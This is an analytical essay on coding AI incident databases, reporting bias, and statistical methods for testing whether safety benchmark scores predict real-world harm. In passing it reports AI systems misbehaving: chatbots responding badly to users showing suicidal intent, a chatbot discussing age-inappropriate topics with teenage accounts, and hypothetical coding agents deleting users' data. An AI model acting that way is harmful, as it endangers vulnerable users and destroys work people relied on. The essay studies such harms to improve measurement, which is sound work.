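Coding an incident means classifying it, for example by type of harm or cause. Coders usually have only news reports, not the logs and replays an investigator would want. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) presents a scheme designed for this situation. "Open source" here means publicly known.

Suppose a translation app produces an offensive sentence. The coder first labels the system's goal, which is easy to find in the reports. The coder then uses earlier translation incidents and expert knowledge to infer which technology the app probably used. Finally, the coder infers the likely technical causes, such as skewed training data. The coder links each label to passages in the reports, explains it in a comment, and marks it "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is a reasonable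 inference.

In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were marked "potential" rather than "known". The share was probably higher for causes, because the total includes labels for goals, which are nearly always known. The average incident had 1.2 labels for goals, 2.4 for methods and 3.8 for causes. If every goal label was "known", only about 39% of the labels for methods and causes were.

Marking which labels are guesses is good practice, but the distinction is easily lost when somebody adds up the labels to find the most common cause. I worry more about coders relying on earlier incidents to code new ones, though it's hard to avoid when the reports contain so little detail. If coders blame skewed data for the first few translation failures, later coders will expect the same cause, and the database may show a consistent pattern that partly repeats the first guesses.

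Coders' judgments are more reliable when they record what happened and leave the cause open. Walsh and Schulker (2025), of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, took this approach in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*. They selected 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database in which AI had caused or nearly caused tangible harm, and sorted them into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards, which is where a CAST analysis starts.

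Death, injury and property damage were the most common losses, typically because a moving machine came too close to something. People also lost freedom, income or benefits, mostly through systems that helped courts, employers or social services make decisions. Walsh and Schulker conclude that these losses and hazards aren't specific to AI. They don't report how often two coders would have chosen the same categories.

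A hazard such as "came too close" doesn't explain much. In Tempe, it would cover the software's classification errors, the braking delay and the distracted operator. To show why an incident happened, Walsh and Schulker present a full CAST analysis of one case, in which a health system used a model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Black patients in the programme were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

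The engineers had trained the model to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Administrators approved the model without any feedback on how well it worked in practice. Doctors could have been a safeguard, but they trusted the model and showed a similar bias in their own referrals. According to the analysis, handing the decision back to doctors therefore might not help, which nobody could have learned from the incident's hazard code.

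### Can language models do the coding?

Reading thousands of reports takes people a long time, so several projects now use language models to do it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two expert reviewers on 10 incidents. The reviewers worked separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

The experts often disagreed at first. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Several models did at least as well on severity, broad type of risk, and cause, a coarse label covering things like the stage of the system's life at which the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat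 the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of labels.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with 10 incidents, changing one label can move a score by 10 percentage points. The researchers also reported success on the same 10 incidents they had used to improve the instructions. They plan to set aside new incidents for later checks.

The comparison also gives the models an advantage, because the researchers measured the experts against each other but the models against the final labels the experts chose after careful discussion. Two experts disagree whenever either one makes a mistake, while a model disagrees with the final labels mainly when it makes a mistake itself. A model could therefore match the "human" score and still be less accurate than either expert.

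An agreement of 0.31 is a low standard. If two experts read the same reports and barely agree on how serious the harm was, the reports are too thin or the categories too vague, and a better model can't fix either problem. Opus 4.6 gave the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time. That consistency would help in tracking trends, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

### Were the systems "safe by benchmark"?

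*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies to address benchmarks. It covers 1,331 publicly reported incidents that harmed children or plausibly could have, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers coded each incident and assigned it one main failure mode.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
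| Deployment and human context | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of a setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Poor reliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that harm to children comes overwhelmingly from how people deploy and use AI, and that testing models alone isn't enough to anticipate most of it. The paper's title goes further and implies that the systems involved had done well on benchmarks.

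The study contains no benchmark scores, and a reader couldn't use the coded data to look them up because the study doesn't record which company made or deployed each system. Jiao and colleagues write that a model "can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm", which is plausible, but they argue for it only with examples. They fit no statistical models and test no hypotheses.

A "deployment" label also doesn't mean that a benchmark would have missed the problem. Snap put a chatbot called My AI into an app with many young users, and it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a violation of contextual norms. But a test could tell the model that the user is 13 and ask about those topics, and the Washington Post article they cite did find the problem by testing. Testing could also have revealed the potential for some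 misuse. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of classmates. Anyone who had tried the app on a photograph of a clothed teenager would have seen the danger.

A small share of model failures might even be a sign that benchmarks work. If developers used tests to find and fix every dangerous flaw in their models before release, all remaining incidents would have other causes. The table would then show no model failures, but it would be a mistake to conclude that testing models was pointless.

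On a random sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement on failure modes was 0.67. By the usual convention, 0.80 is enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. I think the table's broad ranking probably holds despite this disagreement, because the coders had most trouble telling apart categories in the same row: norm violations from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. For model behaviour to overtake deployment, 292 of the 779 deployment incidents would have to be reclassified.

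Allowing only one failure mode per incident is a bigger problem. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders classed this as a model failure. Yet Jiao and colleagues call the model's error "ordinary" and attribute the severity to the school's response, in which no person checked the alert first. In fault-tree terms, the harm required both the false alarm and the missing check. Other coders could easily have classed the incident as a deployment failure.

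The coders were supposed to choose the cause closest to the harm. This rule tends to favour deployment, because a company trains a model long before somebody uses it in a school. More importantly, a table with one cause per incident can't show how often a bad output and a bad setting combined, which we'd need to know to estimate how many of these harms a better model would have prevented.

The study does support the narrower claim that controls aimed only at malicious users would miss many of the known ways in which children come to harm. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the incidents, and the coders gave malicious use as the main failure in only 100 of them. The girls in Almendralejo had never used the app, so features that protect only an app's own users could not have helped them. Jiao and colleagues therefore recommend that such apps verify the consent of the person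 pictured.

### What reaches a database

The child study depends on what journalists, courts and regulators made public. A fake nude picture or a suicide may well reach the news, while a teenager who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot probably won't. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn against reading their totals as a ranking of what harms children most.

The same bias affects companies and countries. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. The bias can also change over time. Trout and colleagues write that more public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, but individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect the second effect is much stronger, which would mean the database is missing a growing share of harms.

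These problems occur even in aviation, which has decades of official records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. It also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discouraged them from reporting incidents.

If several sources record events independently, the overlap between them can help estimate what they all missed. Suppose one database has 200 incidents of some kind, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database caught 60 of the first one's 200, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all such incidents, there must be about 500 in total:

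total ≈ (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

The two databases together list 290 incidents, so about 210 are missing from both. But this estimate assumes that appearing in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, so they overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimate would probably be too low.

### Why a count is not a rate

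The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI. (Both figures may change as editors add older events.) It would be natural to conclude that AI became more dangerous, but the total depends on three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share of harms recorded

A 55% rise in recorded incidents is equally consistent with a fall or a rise in harm per use. If use doubled and the database recorded the same share of harms as before, harm per use fell by 22%, because 1.55 / 2 ≈ 0.78. If use doubled but the database recorded only half as large a share, harm per use rose by 55%.

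Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing numbers for chatbots and self-harm. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to estimates of the number of people in the US who used chatbots. They also estimated from OpenAI's test results that its default model responded badly to such conversations about 60% of the time until July 2025, and 8% of the time by the end of that year.

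On these figures, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a bad response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who saw only the database's two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 would have got the impression that the share had risen.

The estimate is fragile, though. The whole improvement comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other company's chatbots. That grading also measures how often the models misbehaved, not how many people came to harm. When the researchers allowed for rough uncertainty in their inputs, they estimated a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell. In another 32% of simulations, at least one of the trends was too flat to classify.

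Researchers also have to choose what to count as a use. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that miles driven work well for cars, but a hospital could count every output of its AI software, every decision in which a clinician responded to AI advice, or every patient visit in which the software was running. Suppose five patients are harmed during 1,000 visits, and the software informs 4,000 decisions and produces 200,000 outputs during those visits. That is 5 harms per thousand visits, 1.25 per thousand decisions, or 0.025 per thousand outputs. The rate per output would halve if the software produced twice as many outputs, even if nobody read the extra ones and the same number of patients were harmed.

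### A check against mandatory reports

California's rules for driverless cars allow a rare test of how well a news-based database tracks real events. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database.

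The two monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which could still be chance. Abraham and colleagues then used each source to put every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and trend of incidents. The sources agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

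κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, so the database revealed almost nothing about the phase in the official record.

The test was somewhat harsh because the two sources could not agree in 46 of the 85 months compared. The database had no incidents in those months, which put it in a "no evidenced occurrence" phase that the DMV record never entered. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) In the other 39 months, the sources agreed 13 times, which is more than the roughly 8 expected by chance but still poor.

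The two counts also differ in what they include. The DMV counts collisions in California, while the database's driverless-car incidents come from several places and include complaints about Tesla's marketing and a navigation app's directions during a wildfire. Some of the disagreement comes from these different definitions rather than from biased news coverage, but either cause makes the database's totals unreliable for judging whether driverless cars were becoming safer.

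News coverage can push the count in the wrong direction. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell almost to zero, while the database had slightly more incidents in the next six months than in the six months before. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but the database didn't show the drop in Cruise's collisions.

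Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more by reading incident reports than by only counting incidents. From the reports, they picked out Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the official record. This is a sensible way to use a database, but they had the official record when they made the comparison. A stronger test would give the reports to experts who had never seen that record.

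Dividing incidents by miles driven does not show whether driverless cars became safer. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database had 39 driverless-car incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found a falling trend in the rate and suggest that wider deployment, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But a trend this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.27), and the calculation divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

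### What better records would repair

A duty to report every event above a clear threshold would remove much of the dependence on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues note that current laws fall well short of this. The EU's rules send reports to different authorities and do not require anyone to combine or publish them, while the laws in California and New York cover only a few developers and the most serious events. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes a mandatory federal database of first-hand reports, an anonymous channel for engineers, and public registers of AI systems that officials could link to incidents.

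An anonymous channel would ease the fear of blame that keeps pilots from reporting. Companies have a similar worry. McGregor points out that they need to catalogue their failures to improve their products, but the same records could count against them in a lawsuit. Mandatory reporting would reveal little about deepfake scams, because criminals won't report their own crimes. To study those scams, researchers need surveys of victims and data from platforms.

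Reporting rules would also not solve the coding problem unless the reports contained better evidence. A form with space for only one cause would produce the same kind of table as the child study, with more complete totals. A better form would let investigators list several contributing factors, mark which ones they had tested, and attach the model's version and the relevant logs.

Exposure data should cover those factors too. Suppose that 60% of harmful incidents involve apps without an age check. That sounds damning, but if 60% of all use also happens on apps without one, then these apps cause no more harm per use than the others. If they account for only 20% of use, the picture changes:

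relative rate of harm = (0.60 / 0.20) / (0.40 / 0.80) = 6

Apps without an age check would then have six times as many incidents per use as apps with one. That still wouldn't prove that the missing check caused the difference, since such apps might also attract younger users or run on worse models. But it would be a real association, and finding one requires data on the uses in which nothing went wrong, no matter how many incidents are coded.

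## How would one test whether benchmark scores predict harm?

The most direct test is to measure harm rates for many systems, counting harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and check whether those rates correlate with benchmark scores. Suppose several companies sell coding agents, each built on a different model, and a safety benchmark scores every model from 0 to 100. A researcher wants to know whether agents with higher-scoring models destroy less of their users' data.

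### Designing the comparison

A researcher could compare models, products or uses. Comparing models is simplest because each has one score, but a single harm rate per model combines very different jobs. A product also includes the prompts, filters and permissions around the model. A use is narrower, such as every session in which one company's agent could write to a live database. Narrower units add rows of data without adding scores. A study of 1,000 products built on five models would still have only five scores, so it could reveal very little about the benchmark even if it revealed a lot about the products.

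The harm must be countable in the same way for every agent, such as "the agent deleted or corrupted data that the user wanted to keep". Complaints are a poor measure because a company with better logs or more demanding customers will hear about more problems. A better method is to run the same automatic check for lost data on every session and have reviewers confirm the hits without knowing which model ran the session.

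How much worse one model looks than another can depend on how failure is defined, including whether gibberish counts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports 9,000 responses from each model to the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Gemma almost never did, but it failed to refuse 14.1% of the time, much more often than GPT-OSS.

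The researcher could measure exposure by the number of sessions, though companies rarely publish it. The score should come from the same version of the model that customers used, and the researcher should choose the benchmark before seeing any data on harm. Someone who tests 20 independent scores at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" association even if none of the scores is related to harm.

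The remaining problem is confounders. A careful developer might train a model that scores well and also add good backups, so high scores would go with low harm even if only the backups prevented harm. If customers gave their riskiest work to the highest-scoring models, as in the earlier example, high scores would tend to go with high harm instead.

Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, sketch a similar study of a slower harm, testing whether chatbots contribute to depression. Researchers would follow 13- to 17-year-olds with no earlier diagnosis for 12 months, track their chatbot use through surveys and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. Even then, teenagers who are prone to depression might seek out chatbots, which would make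 chatbots look more harmful than they are. To test a benchmark with this design, researchers would also need the benchmark score of each teenager's chatbot.

### A regression for counts

Once the data are in, the researcher can fit a regression for counts:

E(H) = N × exp(α + βS + γU + δX + m)

- H is the number of harms in one row of data, such as one model's sessions with live databases, and E(H) is the number to expect on average.
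- N is the exposure, here the number of sessions in that row.
- α sets the baseline. When every other term in the brackets is zero, the harm rate per session is exp(α).
- S is the model's benchmark score, in units of ten points, and β is the strength of its association with harm.
- U is 1 for risky uses and 0 for ordinary ones, and γ allows for their different dangers.
- X is any other confounder, such as the users' experience, and δ is its effect. A real study would have several.
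- m is a separate amount for each model, which covers everything about the model that the score misses.

If β is −0.2, a score ten points higher multiplies the harm rate by exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, which means 18% fewer harms per session in comparable use. If β is zero, the score doesn't help predict harm once the researcher has controlled for the other terms.

Because N multiplies everything else, doubling the number of sessions should double the number of harms. The term m prevents the regression from treating the 1,000 products as 1,000 independent tests of the score. Poisson regression, the simplest regression of this kind, also assumes that harms occur independently. But one bad update could make an agent delete hundreds of databases in an afternoon, so the researcher should use a version that allows for clusters, such as negative binomial regression.

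It is safer to adjust only for variables the model couldn't have influenced, such as the permissions a company set before installing the agent. Suppose higher-scoring models ask for confirmation more often before deleting anything, and this prevents accidents. Researchers who adjusted for the number of confirmations would hide the benefit they were trying to measure.

### When the safer model looks worse

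Failing to account for how the models are used can reverse the result. In this example, model A has the higher safety score, and customers trust it with most of their risky work.

| | Risky uses | Ordinary uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: sessions | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model A: harms | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| **Model A: harms per 10,000 sessions** | **10** | **1** | **8.2** |
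| Model B: sessions | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model B: harms | 300 | 160 | 460 |
| **Model B: harms per 10,000 sessions** | **15** | **2** | **4.6** |

A is safer than B in both risky and ordinary uses, yet its overall harm rate is almost twice as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. One way to correct for it is standardisation, which compares the models on the same mix of uses. If half of each model's sessions were risky, A would cause 5.5 harms per 10,000 sessions and B would cause 8.5.

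The 8.2 figure is still right for an insurer covering A's current customers, but a company choosing a model should compare the models' rates for the kind of job it needs done.

In this example the researcher knows which sessions were risky. When nobody recorded that, the E-value gives an idea of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives the formula, where RR is the ratio of the two harm rates:

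E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

A's overall harm rate is 1.78 times B's, so the E-value is about 3. A hidden factor that was three times as common among A's sessions and tripled the chance of harm could explain the whole gap. Risky use is four times as common among A's sessions and multiplies the harm rate by 7.5 to 10, which is more than enough to explain the gap.

A milder version of the problem occurs in real data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures of AI agents and records whether each one led to actual harm. Harm occurred in about 8% of the records for assistants, 8% for agents that need approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But most of the assistants' records are flaws that researchers found and reported responsibly, while more than half of the fully autonomous agents' records are real-world events or safety failures. Giving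 all four groups the same mix of record types changes the shares to about 23%, 28%, 22% and 32%, and most of the pattern disappears. Some of these adjusted figures depend on a single record, so they are more useful as a reason to distrust the raw shares than as estimates of the true ones.

### How little ten models can tell

Suppose the researcher has ten models and finds a correlation of 0.5 between their safety scores and their safety in use. That sounds like a useful benchmark. To calculate the 95% interval, the researcher converts the correlation r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal, adds and subtracts the margin of error, and converts back:

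z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.55

margin = 1.96 / √(10 − 3) = 0.74

The interval on the z scale runs from −0.19 to 1.29, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the benchmark could be an excellent predictor of harm, useless or slightly misleading. A study would need at least 16 models for an observed correlation of 0.5 to rule out zero, and about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size.

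Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) nearly drew a false conclusion from a small sample in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They ran several safety benchmarks for AI agents on the same models. With seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

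Even 18 models may amount to fewer than 18 independent pieces of evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. For n models in groups of k, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of independent models is roughly:

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applied this idea to five models voting on the same question. Their answers had a correlation of about 0.52, so the five votes carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In the study of coding agents, 20 models from four developers could provide only about as much information as seven independent models if harm rates within each developer's group had a correlation of 0.5.

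The researcher can check for this by leaving out one developer at a time. When Wang and colleagues did so, their near-zero correlation varied from −0.22 to +0.39. More test questions would make each model's score more precise but wouldn't add any models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that researchers with very few independent models limit their conclusions to the models they tested.

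### Bunched scores and training towards the test

A study also needs scores that differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose two models get 94% and 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. The gap has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could explain it. If all the models in a study score between 90% and 95%, much of the variation in S is noise, which pulls β towards zero. A researcher might then conclude that the property doesn't matter, when the test had stopped measuring differences in it.

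Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its users can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and the scores are near the highest seen. They compared the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. That count depends on their assumption that a test of 1,000 questions is only as precise as one of about 32, which they made to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed.

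Readers often can't tell how much noise benchmark results contain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Training towards the test distorts scores too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares putting test data into a model's training to rigging an election, with the tests as voters and the models as candidates. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) reports that researchers wrote a new version of a public maths test in 2024, and some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on it. Developers can also distort scores without seeing the answers. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) list unlimited runs as a risk to a benchmark, because a developer could keep adjusting a model until its score went up.

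If developers train towards a benchmark to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to harm, the scores become noisier. If the developers who chase scores also neglect safeguards, high scores could even be associated with more harm. The association might also weaken over time, because developers have a stronger reason to train towards a benchmark once buyers rely on it. The best protection is probably to score every model on questions written after its training ended. Keeping the questions secret may also help. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturated about as much as public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

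### What the scores measure

Even a fresh, precise test may not measure what its name suggests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Results on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capability score. MT-Bench, which grades conversations for how well they match human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability. For comparison, scores on the maths sections of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 0.82.

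But the relationship varied a great deal between tests. More capable models did somewhat worse on tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), with correlations from −0.28 to −0.43. On tests that give a higher safety score to models with less knowledge useful for weapons, the correlations with capability were between −0.81 and −0.88. These models are old now, so the numbers may have changed, but the problem remains for an association study. If a "safety" score mostly measures capability, a high score may predict fewer accidents because capable models make fewer mistakes, but it may not indicate whether a model will help a criminal.

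Whether to adjust for capability depends on what the buyer wants to know. A buyer who only wants to predict accidents doesn't need the adjustment, because a safety score can be useful even if it predicts them only through its correlation with capability. If the buyer already knows how capable each model is and wants to know what the safety score adds, the researcher should include capability in the regression. With few models and a close correlation between the two scores, the regression may not be able to separate their contributions.

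The agent-safety benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit ranked the same 18 models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4% of them. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is too weak to complete the task.

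R-Judge's main score has another flaw. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with outside tests. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, though the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). That is good evidence that both measure willingness to help with harmful requests. After the same adjustment, none of the safety scores had a detectable association with success at ordinary tasks, but the sample could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62. The audit can't show whether any of the benchmarks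 predicts harm in use, because it compared them with other tests and not with records of harm.

Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard averages five benchmarks into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined the four that seem to measure whether models refuse harmful requests, using results for 81 models. On three of them, almost every model passed almost every question. The fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models, but their results apparently reflected more than one tendency. A statistical model with three separate tendencies (refusing direct requests, refusing requests embedded in a longer text, and not reproducing copyrighted material) predicted answers it hadn't seen better than any statistical model with a single tendency.

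The copyright questions stood out the most, perhaps because reproducing a song depends on whether the model has memorised it as well as whether it refuses. Combining the three question types into one score also affected comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal ability still differed on 13 questions, but on only one when the three types were scored separately. Some of the 13 differences may still be real, because the separate scores might have absorbed real differences between the companies. For the coding-agent study, a researcher should use the part of the benchmark closest to the harm instead of the leaderboard's average.

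Benchmark scores depend on the grading as well as the questions. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) paired each set of questions from five benchmarks for harmful answers with each grading procedure, and tested 13 open models. Changing the grader typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the questions did (a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though with 13 models they call this comparison suggestive. On one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the original grader marked 97% of answers unsafe, but only about 12% of the same kind of answers were marked unsafe under JailbreakBench's stricter definition of harm.

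The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same places under most combinations. Those in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned finance model's rank varied by nine places. This instability is a problem for buyers, who probably don't need a benchmark to avoid the worst models and are most likely to be choosing between those in the middle. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud (an average correlation of 0.84) but not for privacy (0.29).

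### Weighting scores by how common each situation is

A benchmark usually gives each question or category the same weight, however often the situation arises in use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose to multiply the failure rate in each category by how common that category is in real conversations:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

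They took refusal rates from a safety benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism, which looks like a small difference. But sexual content appeared in 5.93% of real queries and violence in 0.79%. The expected frequencies are therefore 1.15% and 0.12%, almost ten times apart. (One of the paper's tables swaps the refusal rates of these two categories.)

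This is the same arithmetic as standardisation in the example of models A and B. Yu and colleagues point out that weighting doesn't change the ranking of models, which is true within a single category, but it can change the ranking when the categories are added up. Claude 3 Opus refused more often than the small Llama 3 model on self-harm, hate and violence, and less often on sexual content. The four expected frequencies add up to 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama, almost entirely because sexual requests are so common.

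Few people would conclude that Llama was safer for that reason. Frequencies also need to be weighted by severity, because one bad answer about suicide can matter more than hundreds of explicit stories. The test questions may be harder or easier than real requests in the same category. And how often a category appears in one collection of chats won't match how often it appears in a homework app or a coding agent.

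Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to a rough estimate of copyright liability for a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance of legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.65 million) and the typical damages ($31,591). The result is about $14,000 a year, or $10,000 in their rounder figures. The chance of legal action is the least reliable of these numbers because they divided lawsuits by takedown notices, and most infringing answers never lead to a notice. The real chance is probably much lower. The estimate is still useful because it shows what a researcher would have to measure to get from a test result to a loss.

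Total harm also depends on how many people use a model, so comparing models by total harm can be misleading. Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. Although gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate answers equally often (12.5%), the estimated burden was about 14 times as large for gpt-5.6-sol, largely because ChatGPT had about 20 times as many such conversations. Per conversation, the burden was about 1.5 times as high for claude-sonnet-5. The total is more useful to a health agency deciding where to intervene, while the figure per conversation is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot.

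### Designs that support a causal claim

Assigning users to models at random is the best way to find out what would happen if a company changed models. Risky jobs, careful users and everything else would then be about equally common in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10 and 15 harms per 10,000 risky sessions, the researcher would need about 78,500 risky sessions with each model. Harms are rarer in ordinary uses, so the researcher would need about 235,000 of those sessions with each model. Such an experiment is ethical only if both models are already considered safe enough to sell.

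One experiment shows which of two models causes less harm, but the models differ in many ways besides their scores. To test the benchmark, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with many pairs of models and check whether larger gaps in score go with larger gaps in harm. Ten pairs would still be a small sample, though users' choices could no longer distort each comparison.

A staged release can provide similar evidence without a formal experiment. Suppose a company gives a new model to its northern customers in March and to its southern customers in June. In the north, harms fall from 6 to 4 per 10,000 sessions after the March release. In the south, where customers still have the old model, they fall from 6 to 5.5 over the same period. The estimated effect of the new model is the difference between the two changes:

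(4 − 6) − (5.5 − 6) = −1.5 harms per 10,000 sessions

This assumes that harms in the north would also have fallen by 0.5 without the release. The assumption is more believable if the two regions had followed similar trends before the release, and more believable still if the company chose the order of release at random.

If harm rises after an update and falls again when the company rolls it back, an unrelated trend becomes a less likely explanation. But companies usually roll back an update after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. Publicity about the problem may also make users more careful. Rolling back the update for a randomly chosen half of users first would address most of these objections. Parikh and colleagues suggest looking for similar opportunities when a platform changes its safety filters or a government introduces new rules.

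All these designs usually assume that one user's model doesn't affect another user's outcome. Coding agents can easily break this assumption. Suppose colleagues share databases, and the researcher counts each data loss against the model used by the person who lost the data. Model A's agents cause 10 losses per 10,000 sessions and model B's cause 15, but each loss is equally likely to hit a user in either group. Both groups will then report 12.5 losses per 10,000 sessions, and the researcher will see no difference even though B is more dangerous.

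Recording which agent deleted the data would fix this example, but not cases in which one agent corrupts a file and another later acts on it. The researcher could instead assign each company to one model, but the estimate would be considerably less precise. With 2,000 sessions per company and a correlation of just 0.001 between sessions in the same company, 100,000 sessions would give about the same precision as 33,000 independent ones.

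Misuse can cause the opposite error. If a safer model refuses to help fraudsters, some of them will switch to a less safe one. This moves their fraud to the other model without preventing it, so comparing the two models will exaggerate how much fraud the safer one prevents. Assigning whole companies to one model or the other won't solve this, because the fraudsters can still go elsewhere.

Parikh and colleagues raise another difficulty: chatbots adapt to their users. Two teenagers assigned to the same chatbot may end up with very different companions, and the developer may update both halfway through the study. A randomised experiment can still measure the average effect of giving people that chatbot during the study. The result may not apply to next year's version, though, and a benchmark that predicted harm across versions would be especially valuable for judging whether it does.

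## How well have test results predicted failures in deployment?

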